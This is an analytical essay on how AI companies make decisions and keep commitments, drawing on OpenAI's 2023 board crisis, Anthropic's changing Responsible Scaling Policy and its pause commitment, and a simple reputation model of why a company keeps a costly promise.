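Allison took much of the organisational-process model from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a study of businesses by Richard Cyert and James March. They described a firm as a coalition whose members bargain over what it should do and never fully agree. The members settle on minimum standards, such as enough profit, enough sales and few enough complaints. Allison thought that government departments worked the same way. Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4% more money but cut its share of military spending, and the Air Force protested furiously. A desire for more money would not explain the protest, but keeping up its share was one of the Air Force's standards.

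The standards can conflict, and Cyert and March thought that firms cope by attending to them one at a time. Each problem goes to the part of the firm most concerned with it, which applies its own standards. An AI company might tighten its safeguards one month because its safety staff are handling a bad test result, then loosen them two months later because its sales staff are handling customer complaints. This could happen without anyone changing their mind or, perhaps, noticing the conflict. The same process could produce the mixed messages that OpenAI seemed to be sending to recruits, regulators and investors.

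It could also explain how a company keeps a safety policy for years alongside sales contracts that contradict it. An outsider who has watched the company pursue safety and sales in turn will have good evidence that it cares about both, but almost none about which it would put first if it had to choose.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman, and five days later it brought him back. Most of the available detail comes from sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit. The witnesses were not neutral. Sutskever had a financial stake in OpenAI, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, now runs her own AI company.

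Sutskever, a board member, had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he had discussed them with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, in a disappearing email, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. The four directors then voted unanimously to fire Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

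Some of the complaints were about safety procedures. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust* also quotes her testimony that he told different people opposite things. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them.

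After the firing, McCauley heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees and calling the firing "an evil coup". Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to the entire staff, and hundreds of employees said they would go. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed and joined the vote to reinstate Altman, which he described at the trial as "a Hail Mary". Toner and McCauley left the board.

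Both votes can make sense in the rational-actor model. If the board's goal is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, it should fire a chief executive whose reports on safety it can't trust. If it then learns that the likely alternative is most of OpenAI's staff working for Microsoft, taking him back may be the lesser evil, even though its goal hasn't changed. But this explanation comes too easily. If the board had held out and OpenAI had collapsed, the model could have explained that equally well, using Toner's reason. The executives and Toner appealed to the same mission in the same meeting, and the mission didn't settle which outcome was better.

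The rational-actor model also doesn't explain why the directors were so badly prepared for a reaction they might have foreseen. The organisational-process model explains this better. The board could fire a chief executive with a single vote, but it had few routines for anything else. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure relied on its leaders to keep the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reports, so the directors depended on information from the man they were judging. When they went around him, they got much of their evidence from one executive, Murati. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked her account with other people it concerned, and that it hadn't occurred to him to check with Brockman. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role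 in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. But the organisational-process model predicts that a company will act much as it did the day before, so it would not have predicted the firing.

The bargaining model fits the whole episode best. The directors had the votes to fire Altman, but they could not make employees stay. Most of the staff supported him, and Microsoft had offered to employ them. Alliances also changed quickly. In October, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and at one point Sutskever supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later, the two voted together to fire Altman.

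People also wanted Altman back for different reasons. Murati had supplied the evidence against him but still supported his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, as Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, signed a letter calling for his reinstatement. She testified that she had feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, so not every signature on the letter was a vote of confidence in Altman.

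Under the bargaining model, we should also expect that if the directors most worried about safety lose their seats, the staff who share their worries will lose influence. This is roughly what happened at OpenAI. Campbell thought the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team soon after Sutskever left in May 2024, and told Campbell at the end of that year that it was dissolving her team too. This is only weak support for the model, because Campbell also described a longer shift from research to commercial products, which might have led to the same decisions under the old board.

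The drawback is that this kind of explanation requires detailed knowledge. In November 2023, very few people could have known about the memo or where its screenshots came from. Even the people involved disagree about what happened. Sutskever testified that during the crisis other directors were more supportive of a merger with Anthropic than he was, and that Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly denied this, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

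Someone using a much cruder version of the unified-agent view, which assumes only that OpenAI would do what it took to survive, would have predicted Altman's return as soon as the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever, Murati, Campbell and the executives had different aims, but they all needed the company to survive. That shared goal made OpenAI act like a single agent that week, but almost any organisation has the same goal, so knowing OpenAI's mission added little to the prediction.

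### When a written policy pulls a company together

A company can also become more unified without a crisis. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has described how Anthropic's RSP made the company more unified on one problem, resistance to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, such as disguising a question about biological weapons. Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

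Building good classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure other companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and didn't all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, only some of them would have made the work a priority, and the protection would have been weak because a gap anywhere can let a jailbreak through.

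The RSP gave them that goal in writing. An officer responsible for it took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the protections and met regularly with the departments involved. When Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. After that, Karnofsky says, staff considering a change would often point out that they'd have to explain it in the next update. In Cyert and March's terms, someone now had to consider customers' complaints and the risk of misuse together, instead of different people handling them at different times.

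Karnofsky helped to design the policy, works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral witness. We also can't know what would have happened without the RSP. But he reports problems with the policy, which makes his account easier to believe. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved so much effort. He says the information security standard left staff confused about what they were supposed to achieve, because one reading of it was easy to meet and another was out of reach. The safeguards that the policy seemed to require for more powerful models looked impossible to build in time without a pause that might last years. Karnofsky thinks this distorted the company's planning and its assessment of risks.

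He concludes that a policy coordinates people best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. If so, how unified a company is can vary from one subject to another. In 2025 it would have been reasonable to treat Anthropic as a single agent that was determined to stop jailbreaks about biological weapons, and much less reasonable to treat it as one with a settled plan for securing its future models. (Whether the policy also bound Anthropic to pause is a separate dispute.)

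### Founders in control

If bargaining makes companies hard to predict, a company controlled by one person should be easier to predict. Some people add that such companies are also less careful. They point out that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one person, seem to have a worse safety record than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where control is more spread out.

A controlling founder makes a company more predictable only in a limited sense. An outsider has fewer people to understand, and can learn a lot from what the founder has said and done. But nobody can stop a founder who changes his mind, whereas a committee tends to keep its members near their usual position. Founders also differ from each other more than committees do, so knowing that a company has a controlling founder tells us little unless we also know who the founder is. Founder control also doesn't last forever.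 Musk insisted on control of OpenAI when its founders discussed a for-profit structure in 2017. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted that control to pass to his children when he died. Altman was the defendant and had good reason to make Musk look bad. Still, if control did pass to an heir, understanding the founder would no longer help outsiders predict what the company will do.

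The evidence that founder control makes companies less careful is thin. Campbell supported the claim somewhat when she testified that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Musk's own lawyers had called her to testify, so she had no obvious reason to say this unless she believed it. But a comparison of six companies can't show much, and it isn't clear which group some of them belong in. Anthropic's founders have their special voting share, and Google's two founders have long held about half the votes in its parent company. People who like taking risks may also be more likely to insist on control, in which case making them share it might help less than the comparison suggests.

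Another argument against founder control applies even if founders are as careful as committees on average, as long as they vary more. A very reckless founder can speed up the whole industry by releasing a dangerous model, while a very careful one can pause only his own company. Reckless founders then do more harm than careful ones do good, so the extra variation makes everyone less safe. The usual reply is that if the industry is heading for disaster anyway, variation is the only hope, since a committee is unlikely to do anything unusual enough to prevent it. This reply works only if one exceptionally careful company can change what the others do. If it can't, the argument against founder control seems stronger.

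### When the unified-agent view should predict well

The missile crisis should have been an ideal case for the rational-actor model, since a small group under one president faced the threat of nuclear war. Allison found that routines and bargaining mattered even there. But they mostly affected the details. All three models make some strong American response likely, and the organisational-process and bargaining models help explain why it was this particular blockade at this time. Similarly, the unified-agent view should be fairly good at predicting whether an AI company will try to match a rival's new model within a year, but worse at predicting the month of release or whether an employee will stop a suspicious test.

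Concentrated control helps prediction most when the person in charge can carry out the decision as well as make it. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which always went back to its old shape. Musk can decide by himself that xAI will release a model, but he needs the engineers' cooperation to ensure that they all follow a security rule. Predicting whether they will follow it therefore requires some knowledge of the engineers.

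Repeated decisions help too, because outsiders can learn from each one. A company that has released ten models has shown a lot about how it weighs speed against testing. But it has also built up routines, and as long as circumstances stay the same, the rational-actor and organisational-process models predict the same thing. Their predictions can differ when the tradeoffs change. If a safety test that used to take a day started to delay every release by a month, a rational actor that no longer thought the test worth the delay would drop it at once, but an organisation might keep running it for a long time out of habit.

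Allison noticed a similar lag in wars. In all five cases he examined, the government surrendered some time after the losses from fighting began to outweigh the gains. He thought the usual trigger was a shift in power towards people who had opposed the war. He applied this to North Vietnam, but it never surrendered, so that prediction went untested. An AI company may likewise keep an expensive safety policy for years after most of its leaders have stopped believing in it, then drop it within weeks when the executive who championed it leaves. Someone using the unified-agent view could correctly predict that the company would drop the policy but be badly wrong about when.

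High stakes can unify a company or divide it, depending partly on whether the people involved stand to lose the same thing. Leaders pay attention, and people who would otherwise have dealt with the problem separately work on it together. But people also fight harder when they think the decision matters. The threat to OpenAI's existence united most of its staff, while the question of what its mission required divided the board from the executives.

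A company with an internal conflict is easier to predict when one side is clearly stronger, because the company will mostly act as if the other side didn't exist. It is hardest to predict when the sides are nearly equal, because the result can then depend on the voting rule, as it did for the three officers deciding whether to pause, or on who is away that day. Outsiders can seldom tell how evenly matched the sides are. In early November 2023, most outsiders saw OpenAI as a successful company with a popular chief executive, and they had no way of knowing that four of its six directors were preparing to fire him.

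## What counts as a company's promise

Outsiders who can't tell which side is winning inside a company have a good reason to want a promise from it, because a promise is supposed to hold whoever wins. But most of what companies say about their future conduct falls short of a promise. Suppose a journalist asks a chief executive whether outside testers will examine her company's next model before its release. She could give any of these answers:

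| Kind of undertaking | Answer | What the journalist is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "You have our word that they will." | The testing itself, unless those who received the promise release the company from it |
| Statement of intention | "That's what we intend." | An honest report of the current plan |
| Prediction | "I expect they will." | An honest and reasonably careful estimate |
| Revisable policy | "Our policy is to have every model tested." | Testing while the policy stands, and changes only by the announced procedure |
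| Aspiration | "We'd like to get to that point." | Some real effort |

If the company later releases the model untested, it has clearly broken its word only if she gave the first answer. If she gave the second, she may just have changed her mind. But any of the five answers could have been a lie if she didn't mean it when she gave it. Whether a company was sincere is therefore a separate question from whether it kept its word.

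People use the word "commit" for promises, plans and policies alike, which blurs the differences between them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a criticism of the policy's 2026 rewrite, quotes Anthropic employee Drake Thomas as saying that no version of the RSP was particularly clear about what a "commitment" was or what would follow from violating one.

People can also make a promise without using any special word. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explained promises by the expectations they create. Roughly, if I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, and we both understand this, then I owe it to you unless you release me or I have some special justification. Scanlon also thought that people who promise nothing still have a weaker duty to take reasonable care not to give others false expectations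 about what they will do, if those others could lose a lot by relying on them. So a company that never promised anything can still have wronged the people who relied on it.

### Who can promise for a company

Scanlon's account is about one person speaking for herself. Someone who speaks for a company also needs authority to bind it, which makes her words count as the company's promise. The law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, recognises two main kinds: actual authority, which comes from what the company has told the speaker she may do, and apparent authority, which comes from what the company has led the other side to believe she may do.

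An English case from 1964, *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, shows how apparent authority works. A director of a property company hired a firm of architects while acting as managing director. The board had never appointed him to that post, but it knew he was acting in it and let him continue. When the company refused to pay the architects, the Court of Appeal held that it had to, because the board had allowed him to appear to have authority to hire them.

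Apparent authority has to come from the company, which can create it by giving someone a title, sending her to a summit or letting her negotiate. An employee can't create it by claiming to have it. A chief executive who tells an investor about the company's strategy has about as much apparent authority as anyone could. A researcher who defends the company's policy in an online argument has very little, though he may be pointing to a document that the board approved. Even a chief executive's apparent authority has limits. People expect her to be able to sign a large contract, but they might reasonably wonder whether she can restrict the company's main product indefinitely without asking the board.

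Most safety commitments are not contracts, so these rules don't settle whether anyone could enforce them in court. They are still useful for deciding whether a company gave its word, because they cover both what the company did to make the speaker look authorised and whether the listener was reasonable to believe it.

A company's contracts survive when the people who signed them leave. Otherwise, nobody would lend to a company for thirty years. The same should be true of its promises. If OpenAI owed its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, it still owed the team that computing power after Sutskever left. Statements of intention are different, since they only describe what the current leaders plan, and a new chief executive may plan something else. An assurance can also be personal, as when a founder says "not while I'm in charge", and nobody should expect that assurance to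 outlast the founder's job.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, did not work at Anthropic when it published version 1.0. He now thinks unilateral pause commitments were never a good idea. He may be right, but his opinion can't release Anthropic from any commitment it made before he arrived.

It is harder to say who could release a company from a safety commitment. A lender can forgive a company's debt, but no one can speak for everyone a dangerous model might harm. Companies usually deal with this by keeping the power to change their commitments themselves, which is convenient for them and also makes it doubtful that the commitments are promises at all.

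### The frontier assurances

Gwern Branwen and Dustin Moskovitz came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would release only second-best models. As Branwen understood the plan, Anthropic would catch up only after a competitor released something better than Anthropic's public models, so that it would neither speed up the race nor drop out of it. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, reportedly had the same impression. Employees seem to have repeated the assurance. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier" and gave this as a reason to worry less about the company.

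For a while, Anthropic behaved as if this was its policy. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it said publicly that it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Branwen thought the first two generations of Claude fitted what Amodei had told him. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and it has released frontier models regularly since.

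There are several ways to read this, some much worse for Amodei than others. The listeners may have mistaken a description of current plans for a promise. Amodei may have spoken carelessly, in a way bound to mislead people. He may have made a real commitment and later changed his mind. He may have chosen words that would reassure an investor without committing him to anything, or he may have lied. Or he may have misled himself about how long the plan would last under competition.

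The first reading is hard to believe on its own, because several people came away with much the same impression, though they moved in overlapping circles and may have influenced each other's memories. An outright lie doesn't fit well with the first two years, when Anthropic did hold back. It's harder to choose between the other readings without knowing what Amodei said. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, concedes that the evidence is largely private and that outsiders will find it ambiguous.

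Amodei could speak for the company, since he was its chief executive discussing its strategy, but it is unclear whether he made a promise or described an intention. On Scanlon's account, this depends on whether he was trying to assure his listeners of something he knew they wanted to be assured of. That seems more likely with an investor deciding whether to put money in than with a curious writer. But an investor who thought the point essential could have asked for it in writing, and no written version has come to light.

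Even if Amodei only reported an intention, he should have told investors when the plan changed if he knew they were counting on it. As far as the public evidence shows, nobody told them, and people learned of the change from a product launch. The employees who say the restraint was once a priority but never a commitment may be right, in which case Anthropic didn't break a promise. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic left so many supporters with the wrong idea.

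### The pause commitment in successive versions

The pause commitment should be easier to judge, because Anthropic wrote it down. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build models before it could follow the procedures for their level. It expected the next level's safeguards to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two, and it committed to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

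Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. It gave the danger of a "race to the bottom" as the reason.

The same document allowed Anthropic's board to amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that the company recorded any change in the public document before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level, but it could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI could help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen the policy only in consultation with governments.

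Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP contained a commitment to pause, a right to change it, and a prediction that the changes would mostly be small. A reader who took all three seriously would have expected the tests and thresholds to change and the pause rule to survive. The British government had similar grounds to expect this. When it called for such policies, Anthropic responded with a statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it described the RSP as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and singled out the commitment to pause as perhaps their most notable feature.

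The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider escape clause, meaning a provision that lets a company relax its commitment under stated conditions. As worded in version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that the risk it added would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Loosening the 2023 policy had required a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, whereas a careless competitor might now be enough. Anthropic had also accepted a version of the excuse that its 2023 footnote had ruled out.

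This clause was in a footnote on the thirteenth page. At the front of the document, Anthropic still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The body required Anthropic to pause training in some circumstances. For example, if one model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, Anthropic would not train another equally capable model until that security was in place. Williams and Freund conclude that the footnote made all the old commitments conditional in principle.

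In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It kept that wording in version 3.4, published in July.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and this delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their standard before going ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Williams and Freund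 point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless, but now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors are careful or far behind.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. This may reassure someone who trusts Anthropic's leaders, but every company is free to pause, so the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

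Anthropic made these changes under its general right to amend the policy, without needing the old escape clause. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, had not yet arisen. People can normally tell from an escape clause when they should stop relying on a commitment. The clause is much less informative if the company can also rewrite the commitment when the clause doesn't apply.

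### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves the speaker free to decide whether to perform, as in "I'll pay you on Friday unless I decide not to." Habryka makes a similar objection to the old RSP. In his view, it never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the most important condition was whether its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. If they didn't, they could change the policy. He compares it to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them.

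A company can't break a promise it never made, but Habryka complains that Anthropic employees told him it had made one. He says that on more than a dozen occasions they described the RSP as tying the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew do to him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. By his account, they contrasted it with any vague assurances about the frontier and invited him to hold Anthropic to it. Some also told him that Anthropic aimed to protect its models against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

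His main written example is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment, and said the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. After the 2026 rewrite, Hubinger said he had defended the clarity of the conditions and had never claimed they wouldn't change. He added that he had always expected such policies to reduce risk mainly by leading to regulation, which he now thinks is extremely unlikely.

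Hubinger's defence is partly sound, because he had said what the policy requires, which is a separate question from how long it will last. But the critic had asked what Anthropic would do. Answering that question by quoting a policy, without mentioning that the company can change it, encourages people to treat the policy as a promise.

Karnofsky denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core goal of policies like the RSP. He wanted them to push companies to work on safeguards and to give regulators something to build on, and he points out that the early proposals he worked on allowed for escape clauses. He thinks people should have expected the first attempt at a new kind of policy to change drastically, but he wishes the original RSP had given less of an impression of unilateral commitment. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself has been clear and consistent about this.

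Karnofsky is surprised, though, that the critics have given so few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says relying on the RSP harmed them. It matters less for deciding whether there was a promise, since people can break promises that nobody relied on. Some of the specifics are also public, including Hubinger's comments and the statement to the British government.

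Another Anthropic employee argues that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. This is right for a revisable policy. Its audience is entitled to the announced procedure, which matters because a board vote and a public notice make it harder to drop a safeguard quietly. Anthropic appears to have followed the procedure, though it has since relaxed it slightly. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 lets it publish them on the same day. But if the RSP only ever required Anthropic to follow the procedure, Anthropic should not have called it a commitment not to train dangerous models, because it would only have been a commitment to announce such training first.

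Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He credits it with admitting the change openly and early, but argues that breaking a promise does harm even when there is a good reason for it. He now regards everything in the RSP as "only statements of intent" and would like Anthropic's employees to stop using the word "committed". He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time despite serious harm to its own interests.

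Neither he nor Habryka argues that Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka thinks the old RSP was unworkable, and that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to drop it. He had long told employees that no company moving at Anthropic's speed could keep out state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He still thinks people should hold Anthropic accountable for the promise.

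Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They accept that it gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, and they understand why some people have lost trust. But they think it was better to drop the commitment and explain why than to keep it. If Anthropic had honoured the commitment, it might have fallen behind. Relying on the escape clause instead would have given it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even when it wasn't. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has gone further and denied that the change was any kind of U-turn.

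That is hard to reconcile with what Kaplan's colleague Drake Thomas says. Thomas supports version 3.0, but he admits that much of version 1.0, and much of what employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. Since Thomas had strong reason to defend his employer, his admission is better evidence than a critic's memory of a conversation.

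It's hard to name a clause of the RSP that Anthropic broke by rewriting it. But someone who read the policy carefully in 2023, and asked employees what it meant, would have expected the pause rule to last. On Scanlon's account, disappointing that expectation is close to breaking a promise, and is at least a failure to take care. People who began relying on the rule after October 2024 have a weaker complaint, because they could have read the wider escape clause. Anyone who expected Anthropic to keep every detail has a weaker complaint still, because Anthropic had said from the start that it wouldn't.

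### When every speaker is sincere

Hubinger and the colleagues who talked to Habryka may have believed everything they told people. Could Anthropic have deceived the public anyway?

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account of group lies helps to show what counts as a company's promise. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), she argues that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive. But it is hard to work out what a group believes. In one of her examples, the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is addictive and dangerous. Because of the money at stake, they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither, and the company says so in its advertising. If a group believes whatever its members have agreed to treat as its view, the company believes its own advertisements and isn't lying. Lackey thinks this conclusion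 is absurd, since it is hard to imagine a clearer case of a company lying.

Lackey ties a group's beliefs to those of its operative members, the people with the power to decide the matter. Roughly, the group believes something if enough of them believe it and their reasons fit together. In the example of the three officers deciding on a pause, when Officer B voted dishonestly, the company officially found that its model had not crossed the danger threshold, although two of the three officers believed that it had. On Lackey's account, the company does not believe its own finding. If it announced the finding to mislead people, it could be lying, even if the press officer who read out the announcement believed it.

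A promise is a lie of this kind if the people in charge don't mean to keep it. Whether the RSP was such a lie depends on what Anthropic's leaders intended when they adopted it, and there is no good evidence that they were planning in 2023 to drop the pause commitment. Mowshowitz notes that Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause, which suggests that at least some senior staff took it seriously. Habryka doubts that these employees will turn out to have been deceived, because they were senior enough to have helped draft the policy. That is evidence against leaders having deceived their staff, but both groups may have believed in the commitment at the time.

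Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited so much from the impression its employees gave that outsiders shouldn't treat that impression as an accident. The benefits were probably real, since the RSP helped Anthropic answer critics and recruit people who worried about AI. But Anthropic would have had the same benefits if everyone there had been sincere, so the benefits are weak evidence of deceit. Evidence that Anthropic's leaders knew the impression was false and let it stand would be stronger.

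The timing raises some suspicion of that. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Two months later, Anthropic published version 2.1, which still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. A company can consider a change for a long time before deciding on it, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved this one only shortly before the announcement. Still, Anthropic could have added a sentence saying it was reconsidering the commitment, and people deciding whether to work there might have wanted to know.

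A company can also mislead people when nobody in it intends to. Suppose its recruiters, lawyers and security staff are all sincere but never discuss the policy with each other. The recruiters describe it as binding, the lawyers regard the right to amend it as ordinary caution, and the security staff doubt that anyone can meet its requirements. On Lackey's account the company hasn't lied, because the people in charge never believed the recruiters were wrong. But an applicant who takes the job because of what the recruiters said has still been misled. Scanlon's duty of care seems more useful here than the idea of lying. A company that lets hundreds of employees explain its commitments can reasonably be expected to find out what they are saying and correct any mistakes.

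Outsiders may also judge a company less harshly than a person who did the same thing. Uriel Haran tested this in experiments published in 2013 as *A Person–Organization Discontinuity in Contract Perception*, in which people judged contracts broken by either an individual or an organisation. They tended to see an individual's breach as a moral failing and an organisation's as more of a business decision. Haran's explanation is that people are more inclined to think of a contract as a promise when an individual makes it than when an organisation does.

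This leniency makes some sense for commercial contracts, since a company that breaks one can usually compensate the other side, but no payment would make up for breaking a commitment not to build something that could kill thousands of people. Haran's results also may not apply to the RSP, which was never a contract and which Anthropic described in the language of personal promises. *Time* magazine reported the 2026 change as Anthropic dropping the "central pledge" of its safety policy, so at least some of Anthropic's audience had understood it as a promise.

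## Why a company would keep a costly commitment

Anthropic never had to pause under its old policy, and it withdrew the pause commitment once a long pause had begun to look likely. No court would have forced it to pause. A company that can break its word without legal trouble needs some other reason to keep it, and economists usually point to reputation. If the company breaks its word, fewer people will trust it, and their trust is valuable to the company.

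### What a good name is worth

Suppose a company can keep a commitment by paying a one-time cost c this year. Its reputation is worth r a year because it attracts recruits, customers and sympathetic regulators. If the company breaks the commitment, outsiders find out with probability p, in which case the company loses r every year starting next year.

Most companies care less about the future than the present. So the company multiplies anything a year away by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, anything two years away by δ², and so on. Losing its good name costs it δr + δ²r + δ³r and so on for ever, which adds up to δr/(1 − δ). Since this happens only with probability p, the company does better to keep its word if

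c ≤ pδr/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.9, r is 10 and outsiders are sure to notice a breach, the company should be willing to pay up to 90. If they would notice only 30% of the time, the limit falls to 27.

But the people who make a company's decisions may not stay. Suppose an executive has a 20% chance of leaving each year and values the company's reputation only while she works there. Her effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so the most she would accept as the cost of keeping a commitment is about 26, even if a breach is certain to become public. If the commitment costs 50, she is better off breaking it even though the company is better off keeping it.

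People at AI companies may have another reason to discount the future. Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the economy may doubt that a good reputation earned today will matter afterwards. If she puts the chance of this at 30% a year, the limit is about 17.

| Who decides, and what they expect | Most they would pay to keep the commitment |
|---|---|
| The company, if a breach is sure to come out | 90 |
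| The company, if a breach has a 30% chance of coming out | 27 |
| An executive who may leave, if a breach is sure to come out | 26 |
| The same executive, if a breach has a 30% chance of coming out | 8 |
| The company, if it is sure to be caught but its name may soon stop mattering | 17 |

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would reach the capabilities that would have triggered the old policy's most demanding safeguards. If they also expected trust to be worth far more during those two years than it is now, r would be larger and the limit would go back up. But the commitment would have burdened the company most just when the long run was hardest to foresee.

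It also matters whether the cost comes all at once or every year. If a safeguard costs c every year, and skipping it in any year risks the company's entire reputation, the company should keep paying only if c is at most pδr/(1 − δ + pδ). With the same numbers, that limit is 9 a year if a breach is certain to be discovered and about 7.3 if the chance is 30%. Poor detection weakens the incentive much less than it does for a one-time cost, because the company would be risking its entire reputation to save one year's cost. With a long pause, by contrast, the company saves an enormous amount by breaking its word once.

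Nobody has measured r for an AI company, but some evidence suggests that it isn't zero. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would make it look more valuable for recruiting than it is.

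Investors seem to care less, and breaking a commitment can improve a company's standing with them even as it damages its standing with others. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades AI developers on how they manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because Anthropic's thresholds had become less precise, and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, the month it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The valuation might have been higher if the company had kept the commitment, but it's at least as likely that investors were glad to be rid of a rule that could have stopped sales.

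The formula also leaves out conscience. Some people keep promises because they think they should, even when nobody would find out if they broke them. An outsider who is sure that a company's leaders are like this can expect the company to keep commitments that the formula predicts it would break, for as long as those leaders are in charge.

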